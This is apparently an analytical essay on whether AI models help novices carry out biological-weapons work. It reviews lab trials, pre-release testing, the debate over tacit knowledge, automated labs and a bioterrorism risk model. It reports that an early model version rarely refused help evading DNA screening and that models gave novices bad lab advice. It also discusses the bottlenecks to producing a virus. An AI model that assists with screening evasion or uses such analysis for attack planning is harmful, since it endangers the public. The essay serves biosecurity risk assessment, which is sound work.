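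Outside testers can catch some mistakes. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before the model's release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes no distinct jump in biological capability. But SecureBio found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate content filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access, which is enough time to run benchmarks and test refusals but very little to recruit biologists and grade their plans.

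The objection weakens the reassuring evidence more than the alarming evidence. Researchers outside the model developers, including Zhang and colleagues, have also found that AI helps people on paper. Independent work by RAND supports the finding that plans still contain fatal errors, but only for chatbots from 2023. For models released in 2026, that finding comes almost entirely from trials that the developers organised, with grading schemes they keep secret to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic uses external graders, but those in the catastrophe trial knew that participants had used its model, since they had to judge how much it had helped. A second group of experts could grade the same plans under the same security, without knowing which model was involved or what the first group had decided.

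## Can novices do more in the laboratory with AI?

Researchers in a laboratory can count the living cells and read the finished DNA, whereas graders of a written plan have to judge whether it would work. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work is the Active Site trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025, which found no significant benefit. However, so few participants finished the work, with or without AI, that the trial can rule out only a very large benefit. A later study of the participants' notebooks and chats suggests that bad advice from the models caused many of the failures, and newer models no longer make some of those mistakes.

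### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the developers whose models it tested, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

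The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Those with AI could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and couldn't replicate on its own, and scientists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza. Participants also had a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. For each task, they got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

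Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be whether a person finished all three core tasks.

Active Site gives these completion rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
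|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

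AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it. The P value was 0.059, just short of the usual cutoff of 0.05. This means that if AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. But growing cells was one of four tasks that the team tested separately in this way. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would look this good is

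$$1 - 0.941^4 \approx 22\%.$$

The result for cells is stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions: 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, since AI might affect who stays, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. So AI probably helped novices grow cells, although they were fairly good at it without AI.

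### What four successes against five can show

A confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is extremely wide. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the interval is compatible with a success rate of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% with AI. If two more people had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the totals would have been six with AI and four without, and AI would have appeared to help.

This result makes a true doubling of the success rate less likely but doesn't rule it out. If 4% of novices could finish without AI and 8% could finish with it, a trial of this size would still have about a 5% chance of producing four or fewer successes with AI and five or more without it.

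The team had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. Outside forecasters also expected completion to more than double. The trial clearly rules out an increase of over 20 percentage points under these conditions, but the confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates still includes the assumed ratio of about 2.15. People were surprised partly by how little AI helped and partly by how hard the work was for everyone.

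The difference in percentage points matters more for estimating risk, because it gives how many more people succeed out of every hundred. The ratio could matter more for predicting results when more novices can finish without AI because they have longer than eight weeks or easier work.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is about four times the size of their trial, which cost $1.9 million according to an essay for METR by Luca Righetti, one of its co-authors.

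Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more out of their data. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the team chose the model after seeing how few people had finished.

The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for finishing the core tasks, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. This is sensible if AI helps about equally with every task, but less convincing if AI helps people grow cells while giving them bad advice about DNA. The participants' conversations with the AI models suggest that this happened.

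### Getting further without finishing

Someone who fails at the last step and someone who never starts both count as failures in the main result. Hong and colleagues therefore split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group did better on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

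This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be, because the steps weren't independent. The same people attempted all of them, and someone had to complete the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a small early lead could carry through a whole task. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

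Before the trial, the team had also registered a partial goal for each task. The AI group did better on all of these except the one for producing a virus, where it did slightly worse.

Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That seems right for novices who lacked only time, since a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks. The argument applies less to novices who got stuck on a step they couldn't do, because getting stuck at a later step still leaves them without a virus. The trial ended too soon to show how many novices lacked only time and how many were stuck.

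Other parts of the design made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. They did the core tasks with some parts simplified, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Nine of the 153 participants finished all three tasks, but they couldn't necessarily have built a virus on their own.

### Why YouTube beat the chatbots

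Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The comparison is slightly biased against AI, because participants could spread their questions over several models. They sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, and Hong and colleagues suspect that text conveys this kind of tacit knowledge less well.

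Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' loss of confidence wasn't simply due to having a worse time overall.

Pessimists have pointed out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that participants just needed to use AI more often, though it is inconclusive because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

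### Bad hands or bad advice?

The poor results for assembling DNA at first seemed to show that most novices planned the assembly correctly but lacked the practical skill to carry it out. They first had to choose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make the correct DNA.

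*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recounted by what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right pieces, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

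So only 29 people had any chance of succeeding at the practical step, and 12 of them (41%) did. This is the highest the success rate for that step could be, because the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the practical work and would then have lowered the rate if they had chosen correctly.

The recount changes the explanation for most of the failures. Of the 48 people who requested materials and didn't succeed, 31 had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and the other 17 had made the right choices and failed anyway. Practical skill was still an obstacle, but a smaller one than the original count suggested.

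The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice about these choices. They also gave poor answers to vague or incomplete questions, which novices are especially likely to ask. Bad advice clearly explains part of the result, but some of the 31 failures may have happened because people left out information or misunderstood a correct answer.

These figures cover only the AI group. They help explain why people with AI failed, but we would need the same recount for the internet group to explain why people with AI did no better than people without it. Under the original, looser count, both groups requested the right materials at similar rates. If the internet group made as many wrong choices in the end, AI gave no advantage on a task that should have suited it well. If the internet group made fewer, AI may have misled people.

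### Would the 2026 models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models on the same kinds of problems. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they handled poorly written questions much better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

This is a reasonable expectation, but better advice in a re-test isn't a measured effect on people. A novice still has to ask the question, believe the answer and carry it out. Some rough arithmetic shows how much could depend on that. Suppose that a 2026 model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and that they had then succeeded at the highest possible rate for the practical step. The expected number of successes would have been

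$$60 \times \frac{12}{29} \approx 25,$$

or about 32% of the AI group, instead of the actual 16%. If everyone who had chosen wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, the number would have stayed at 12.

Better advice about DNA would also have had a limited effect on the main result, because finishing all three core tasks required producing a virus too, and only 18% of the AI group managed that. Even if everyone in the group had assembled the DNA correctly, no more than 18% would have finished, unless the time saved had helped them with the virus. Still, 18% would be nearly three times the 6.6% who finished without AI. The real effect would probably be much smaller, but with that much room for improvement, the 2025 result is a poor guide to a model that no longer makes the same mistakes.

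Most of the newer evidence still comes from testing models by themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. It is closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, since real data can be ambiguous and experiments fail. But it doesn't measure whether novices get further with the model than without it.

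The Active Site trial is still the main controlled evidence about people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a September review of the field, discusses no other large laboratory trial and concludes that AI currently helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. That is a fair summary of the published results, but the digital studies and the laboratory trial differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the physical work.

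### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, with results more favorable to AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

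With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the internet group, but they describe only one additional success, which would bring the total to two.

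Laboratory staff also helped anyone who got stuck. This let the researchers watch people attempt every stage, but it made the two groups more alike, because someone without AI could get advice from an expert instead.

The most useful findings are about how AI fails. In early sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The later version, which used o1, seemed to fix this, but its users complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

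Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies use a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift is easy to see. But such a task may be too hard even with AI. In the Active Site trial, almost nobody in either group could complete the core tasks, so the main result was nearly uninformative. Their other recommendation, to divide the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, seems safer because one early mistake wouldn't stop a person from showing what they can do on later parts.

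### Stronger claims from the British government

Britain's AISI has reported more success with novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI. The UK government went further in its announcement, saying this work "would previously have been out of reach."

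These claims could be correct, and AISI may have seen things in its own studies that Active Site did not. But most of the laboratory results behind the claims remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check how many people took part or how they would have done without AI. In the Active Site trial, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, but so did 55% of the people without it, although experts had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. Someone who saw only the AI group's results might have credited AI with all of that group's success.

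UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes results for a related task, writing a procedure for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored the procedures with a checklist, and AISI checked the feasibility of selected procedures in a laboratory. This is good evidence that AI improves what novices can write, but it doesn't show that they could have carried out the procedures.

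Transformer says AI made success "almost five times more likely," but 4.7 is an odds ratio. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% succeeded with it, or 3.4 times as many. That would still be a much larger effect than anyone has found for practical work.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

A different objection is that the people to worry about are those who already have laboratory skills, not novices. They can ask better questions and carry out good advice, and they are more likely to notice bad advice. Many of the novices who used the wrong DNA were following the models' advice, and an experienced molecular biologist might have caught the mistake. If this objection is right, we can learn little from the trial about the people closest to being able to cause harm.

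A large relative improvement for novices can add less risk than a small one for experts. In an invented example, a novice has a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous project and a trained biologist has a 20% chance. If AI doubles the novice's chance, it adds 0.1 percentage points. If it raises the biologist's chance by a tenth, it adds 2 points, or 20 times as much. Novices would then add as much risk as biologists only if 20 times as many of them tried. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about governments and other well-equipped groups, which may gain little in relative terms but could use a modest improvement to do something more dangerous.

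Optimists can reply that AI may add little risk when experts use it, because a virologist who can already do the work with ordinary tools poses a risk without it. This argument is most convincing for experts working within their own specialty, and less so for a capable scientist from a neighbouring field, who has practical skill but lacks specific knowledge that a model can supply. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help such scientists fill that gap, while specialists mostly gain speed, wider knowledge and help with troubleshooting.

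Some evidence suggests that AI is useful to people with partial training. Chan and colleagues cite CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. But this demonstration doesn't show how well the researchers would have done without the system.

Researchers use AI a lot, but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. This suggests that physical work limits experts too. The finding is still weak evidence about misuse, since scientists doing legitimate research may already have colleagues to ask, whereas an attacker working in secret may not.

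The Active Site team checked whether AI helped some novices more than others. For growing cells, the team found no significant difference between people with more and less biology experience. But everyone in the trial had very little practical experience, so the comparison can't show how much AI would help trained biologists.

By mid-2026, apparently no one had published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts. Righetti explains in his essay for METR that such a trial would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, and if they are working on something new, there is no established result to compare theirs with. The work could also be dangerous, so it would need stricter oversight. He thinks these problems are solvable and that researchers should start piloting such trials now.

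The novice trial is still relevant despite the lack of expert trials. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, concerns help for novices, and the Active Site trial directly tests part of that. There are also far more novices than experts, so even a small chance of success could matter if AI led many more of them to try. But a developer that relied on novice trials for warning could miss the first dangerous effect, because a model might make a trained biologist much more capable while most beginners still used the wrong DNA.

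## Is hands-on know-how a lasting barrier?

Most novices in the Active Site trial failed, partly because the models gave them bad advice. But many people who study biological weapons think the larger obstacle is tacit knowledge, and that better models won't much help beginners who lack it. Others think practice and good coaching can overcome most of that obstacle. If they are right, the 2025 result will go out of date as the coaching improves.

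### Why instructions were not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, makes the fullest case that hands-on know-how is a barrier in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She judges a weapons programme by how well it creates scientific knowledge and passes it on. She gives less weight to materials, equipment and documents, because programmes that had all three still struggled.

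*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet weapon that scientists designed in Russia for production at a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The factory received samples and extensive written protocols but still took five years to produce the weapon. The designers had to come and work alongside the local staff to fill gaps in the local staff's knowledge. Adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, staff and climate took three years of further experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

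Hiring experts didn't solve the problem either. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that hired leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American programme told her that its scientists started from nothing and needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough. She says these were the only two states that succeeded, and only to a limited degree.

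Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) extends the argument to smaller groups: South Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had money and trained scientists, but it never produced an effective biological weapon. Secrecy makes learning harder because covert groups keep their members apart to avoid detection, and people who rarely meet can't teach each other much. Fear of a police visit can also make them stop work, move their equipment or destroy their stocks.

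Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks even experts underestimate all this. When she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he told her it would be easy. She then had him go through the stages one at a time, and he kept thinking of things the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind. (Almost any job sounds harder once someone has listed everything it involves, so this is better evidence that his first answer was careless than that his second was right.)

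### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for SecureBio, use a classification from earlier research:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is what an expert could write down but usually hasn't. A cook who knows when the onions are ready could describe the colour and the smell if somebody asked.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading about it.
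- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A restaurant's staff can serve a hundred dinners in an evening even if none of them could explain the whole operation, and when they leave for different restaurants, that ability is gone.

AI should help most with weak tacit knowledge, since someone only has to put it into words once. But real skills often combine more than one kind of tacit knowledge. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such good measurements of sapphire crystals that Western scientists suspected them of making up the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet physicists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick, which was to grease the thread holding the crystal with oil from human skin. Although the trick can be written down in a sentence, the British team took about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

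Even a year with a good teacher doesn't always enable a researcher to repeat a technique elsewhere. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one delicate preparation. He could do it by the time he left but couldn't repeat it after he returned home. His colleagues suspected a difference in the water, but nobody knew for certain.

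### Skills learned in weeks and skills learned in years

Jia and colleagues reply that "tacit knowledge" has become a label for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay that takes the barrier seriously, begins its explanation with the most basic task in biology, moving liquid from one container to another. Jia and colleagues think a beginner can learn that sort of thing in days. They estimate the following learning times:

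| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an undocumented failure | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom are real barriers for novices, but their main claim is that the simplest route to biological harm needs only the skills at the top. If so, a beginner's lack of expert judgement protects people against some attacks but not all.

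To support its claim that basic skills are easy to acquire, the team cites the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, so they are weak evidence that someone could learn alone and in secret. The times in the table are estimates based on the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not measurements. The Active Site results fit these estimates only loosely, since most novices grew cells within eight weeks but few completed the harder tasks.

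The claim about the simplest route matters more. It is also harder to check, because defending it in public with full technical detail would mean publishing the route.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes nearly the opposite complaint about definitions. She says people who expect AI to overcome the barrier treat tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that somebody could write down, and so leave out the personal and communal kinds. Both complaints seem fair, so anyone who says that AI can or can't supply "tacit knowledge" should specify which skill they mean.

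### What the old programmes show about one person today

The state programmes attempted something much larger than most terrorists would. A government wants a weapon it can make in quantity, store and use reliably. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that each stage takes different skills, and that contamination sometimes defeated both the Soviet and the American programmes. The programmes needed five or twenty years to build an institution, so those figures are a poor estimate of how long one person with more modest aims would need.

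Bad management also accounts for some of the failures. One *Book review* of *Barriers to Bioweapons* remarks that the book's advice on organisation would be useful to scientists generally, because it covers matters such as incentives and keeping the phases of a project together. A person working alone avoids secrecy between colleagues and rivalry between departments, but he also has nobody to learn from. He therefore starts without any communal knowledge, and in that respect is worse off than Aum Shinrikyo.

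Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons policy, argue that information technology has already eroded some parts of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve, according to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024). For example, someone who buys a ready-made kit instead of learning a difficult technique may not know what to do when the kit fails.

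Secrecy, bad management and old equipment can't fully explain the old programmes' problems. In the early 2000s, the Belgian researcher worked openly, with a willing teacher and a good laboratory, and still couldn't repeat the work at home. But he failed at one step in one place, and the New York team did get its experiment to work.

AI directly loosens one historical constraint. Covert groups learned slowly partly because asking an outsider for help risked exposure. A person with a downloadable model can ask it thousands of questions without any outsider knowing. The answers may be wrong, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a beginner could tell. She argues that even correct answers are only more written instructions, like those Stepnogorsk already had. That comparison seems too harsh, since the staff at Stepnogorsk couldn't ask their documents questions.

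### Can AI supply the judgement?

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-5 improved a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. In each round, the model proposed eight to ten variations without scientific guidance from people. Scientists carried them out and reported the results, which the model used to plan the next round. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the standard one, and most of the gain came from a simple change in handling.

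Jia and colleagues think people take months or years to learn to adapt a procedure. But GPT-5 had one number to maximise, got results within a day or two, and had trained scientists to do the physical work. The first results were also unreliable, since many of the eight best variations of the main step did worse when the team retested them. A beginner working alone might have built on a variation that had done well only by chance.

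Models are also getting better at reading raw results. On BioBasicsBench, OpenAI's test of everyday laboratory data, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication DeepTech. Astra still made mistakes that could ruin an experiment. In one task it identified the right patterns but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong sample to continue with.

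AI agents have more trouble choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genetics research. It gave each agent what the laboratory knew at the time, but not what the laboratory decided, and graded the agent's answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

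Those averages include criteria about interpreting earlier results, which the agents handled better. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required stating what something was and 21% on criteria that required a choice or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then added a one-sentence hint to each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. GPT-6 Astra got all five right, though it had only one try at each. One hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. A developer could build this standard scientific advice into a tool, so this weakness may not last long. Another hint specified which feature of the data to judge. Only someone who already knew which feature mattered could have written it, which suggests that experienced biologists will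 get more out of these models than novices will.

One limit of LabBench is that it treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer. Gamow Labs, the company behind it, also has a commercial interest in low scores, because it offers to produce more such tasks for partners. LabBench tests open-ended research, and someone repeating published work has fewer choices to make, so the low scores are more reassuring about novel weapons than about known ones.

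### Robots and laboratories for hire

Robots that do lab work could make hands-on know-how unnecessary. In OpenAI's project, a robot that took instructions in plain English repeated part of the experiment. An improved method beat the standard one by a factor of 2.13 when the robot ran it and 2.39 when scientists did, but the robot's absolute yields were about a tenth of the scientists'. The robot was good enough for comparing two methods, but much less useful to someone who needs the product.

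Someone also has to notice when robots malfunction. DeepTech describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, which connected seven models to two automated laboratories for 4,079 real experiments, mostly simple chemistry such as mixing solutions to match a colour. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. In 20 runs, the equipment began to measure liquids inaccurately partway through, and no one told the models. They got back on target in 12 of the runs. Claude detected the change in one run but kept using data from before it. Kimi, a Chinese model, treated the change as noise.

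Running many experiments can partly replace good judgement about which ones to run. When OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins in six rounds and cut the cost of production by about 40%.

But that laboratory belongs to a company with trained staff. A contract laboratory, which does experiments for paying customers, can do work that a customer lacks the skill to do, but its staff can also ask what the work is for. The barrier then depends less on the customer's skill and more on how carefully companies check customers and orders. Automation could weaken the protection that know-how gives unless those checks also improve.

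### A wall or a cost?

Both sides accept that beginners lack skills and that practice supplies some of them. The crux is whether anything essential remains that coaching can't supply. Suppose a project has ten steps, each attempt at a step takes $t$ weeks, and a novice succeeds at step $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. The expected time is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{t}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a project has ten steps, and each attempt at a step takes two weeks and succeeds one time in ten. The project then takes 200 weeks on average, or nearly four years. If coaching raises the success rate to one in four, it takes 80 weeks. In this case, a lack of know-how delays the project, and better coaching shortens the delay. But if one step has almost no chance of success without a teacher in the room, that step effectively blocks the project, because $T$ becomes enormous and coaching on the other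 nine steps hardly reduces it.

The evidence suggests that a lack of basic bench skills slows novices down but doesn't stop them. A lack of know-how could plausibly still stop them from joining many stages into one project, because no published trial has asked novices to do that. The historical cases can't settle the question, because their staff had either written instructions or a teacher beside them, and a chatbot is somewhere between the two. It can answer questions and look at photographs, but it can't physically guide someone's hands.

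A trial with harmless tasks could distinguish between the two possibilities. One group of novices would use a chatbot, a second would consult a human expert only through the text and pictures a chatbot can use, and a third would have the same expert beside them at the bench. If the second group did about as well as the third, the necessary know-how could be conveyed through text and pictures, and a good enough model could supply it. If the second group kept getting stuck at a step that the third got past, improving the model's advice would probably not help. The trial would have to run for much longer than eight weeks, because slow progress is hard to distinguish from no progress at first.

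## Turning test results into risk estimates

Even if a trial showed that a chatbot lets many more novices make a virus, a government wouldn't know how much more likely an epidemic had become, because that also depends on how many people would want to cause one, whether anyone would stop them, and whether the virus would spread. Some researchers have estimated each of these factors and multiplied the estimates. The hardest factor to estimate is how many people would try, which capability tests don't measure.

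### Six inputs

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the fullest worked example. Righetti, who also co-authored the Active Site trial, models a single threat in which one to five people, without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, build a known virus and release it. He counts the result as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die. He suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI because they leave out larger groups, states and weapons such as anthrax.

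The yearly chance of such an epidemic is

$$P = E \times \sum_{\text{groups}} (A \times L \times O \times R).$$

Here $A$ is the number of people in a group who could afford the equipment, and $L$ is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory. Of those, a share $O$ would also obtain the materials, avoid the police and get past other practical obstacles. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year, and $E$ is the chance that a release starts an epidemic. Multiplying $P$ by $D$, the average number of deaths in an epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year.

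Righetti then supposes that AI has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who produce an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that experts score at 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2023 study, where teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5. No published trial has found anything like the hypothetical laboratory result, and the Active Site trial found no significant benefit from AI even with an easier virus.

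These are his rounded inputs, with an arrow wherever he changes one for the AI scenario:

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles ($O$) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

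He puts $E$ at about 20% and $D$ at 2.5 million deaths in both cases. For biology PhDs today, the four numbers in the column multiply to about 0.0060 attacks a year. Adding the other two groups and multiplying by $E$ gives

$$0.2 \times (0.0060 + 0.0020 + 0.0007) \approx 0.17\%.$$

With the AI scenario's numbers, it becomes

$$0.2 \times (0.0121 + 0.0436 + 0.0132) \approx 1.4\%.$$

Righetti's own estimates are 0.15% today (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% with AI (90% range 0.15% to 13%). They differ from the figures above because he gave each input a range instead of a single value, then took the median result of 100,000 random combinations.

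His summary table describes $O$ as the share who "would still be caught or stopped," which is the opposite of how he uses it. His detailed section on this input gives nearly the same figures as success rates (65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups), and his totals fit that meaning better. He estimates that 89,000 people could carry out such a project today. The table's rounded inputs give about 152,000 if $O$ is the share who get through, and about 278,000 if it is the share who are stopped.

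The text of the same section also says he settled on 50% for the less expert groups, which doesn't match either table. With 50%, the two results would be 0.2% and 2.0%. Changing this one entry makes a noticeable difference, but a small one compared with the range of 0.15% to 13%.

Righetti reports that "expected deaths" rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but these figures are also medians. A few simulated combinations produce enormous death tolls, which pull the average far above the median. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), his 90% ranges imply averages about four times as high as the medians. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year so that governments can compare the risk with the cost of safeguards. That comparison should use the average, so his headline number is probably too low given his own assumptions.

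### How many people would try?

Some of the inputs rest on good data. American universities award about 435,000 science and engineering bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplies this by 25 to include past years' graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 23 million people, which he rounds to 20 million. He can base the estimate of deaths on centuries of natural pandemics.

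The estimated laboratory success rate comes mostly from expert opinion and depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who try for a month, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. The experts he surveyed thought that under 1% of science graduates would succeed within three months, but about 7% would within a year. Most of today's few successes would therefore come from unusually persistent people. AI would add the most risk by helping people succeed before they would have given up, so short trials like Active Site's are more relevant than they might seem.

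The ranges for science graduates show where the uncertainty is largest:

| Input | 90% range | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 10 million to 40 million | 4 |
| Could make a virus | 0.1% to 4% | 40 |
| Would get past other obstacles | 10% to 70% | 7 |
| Would try in a given year | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 100 |
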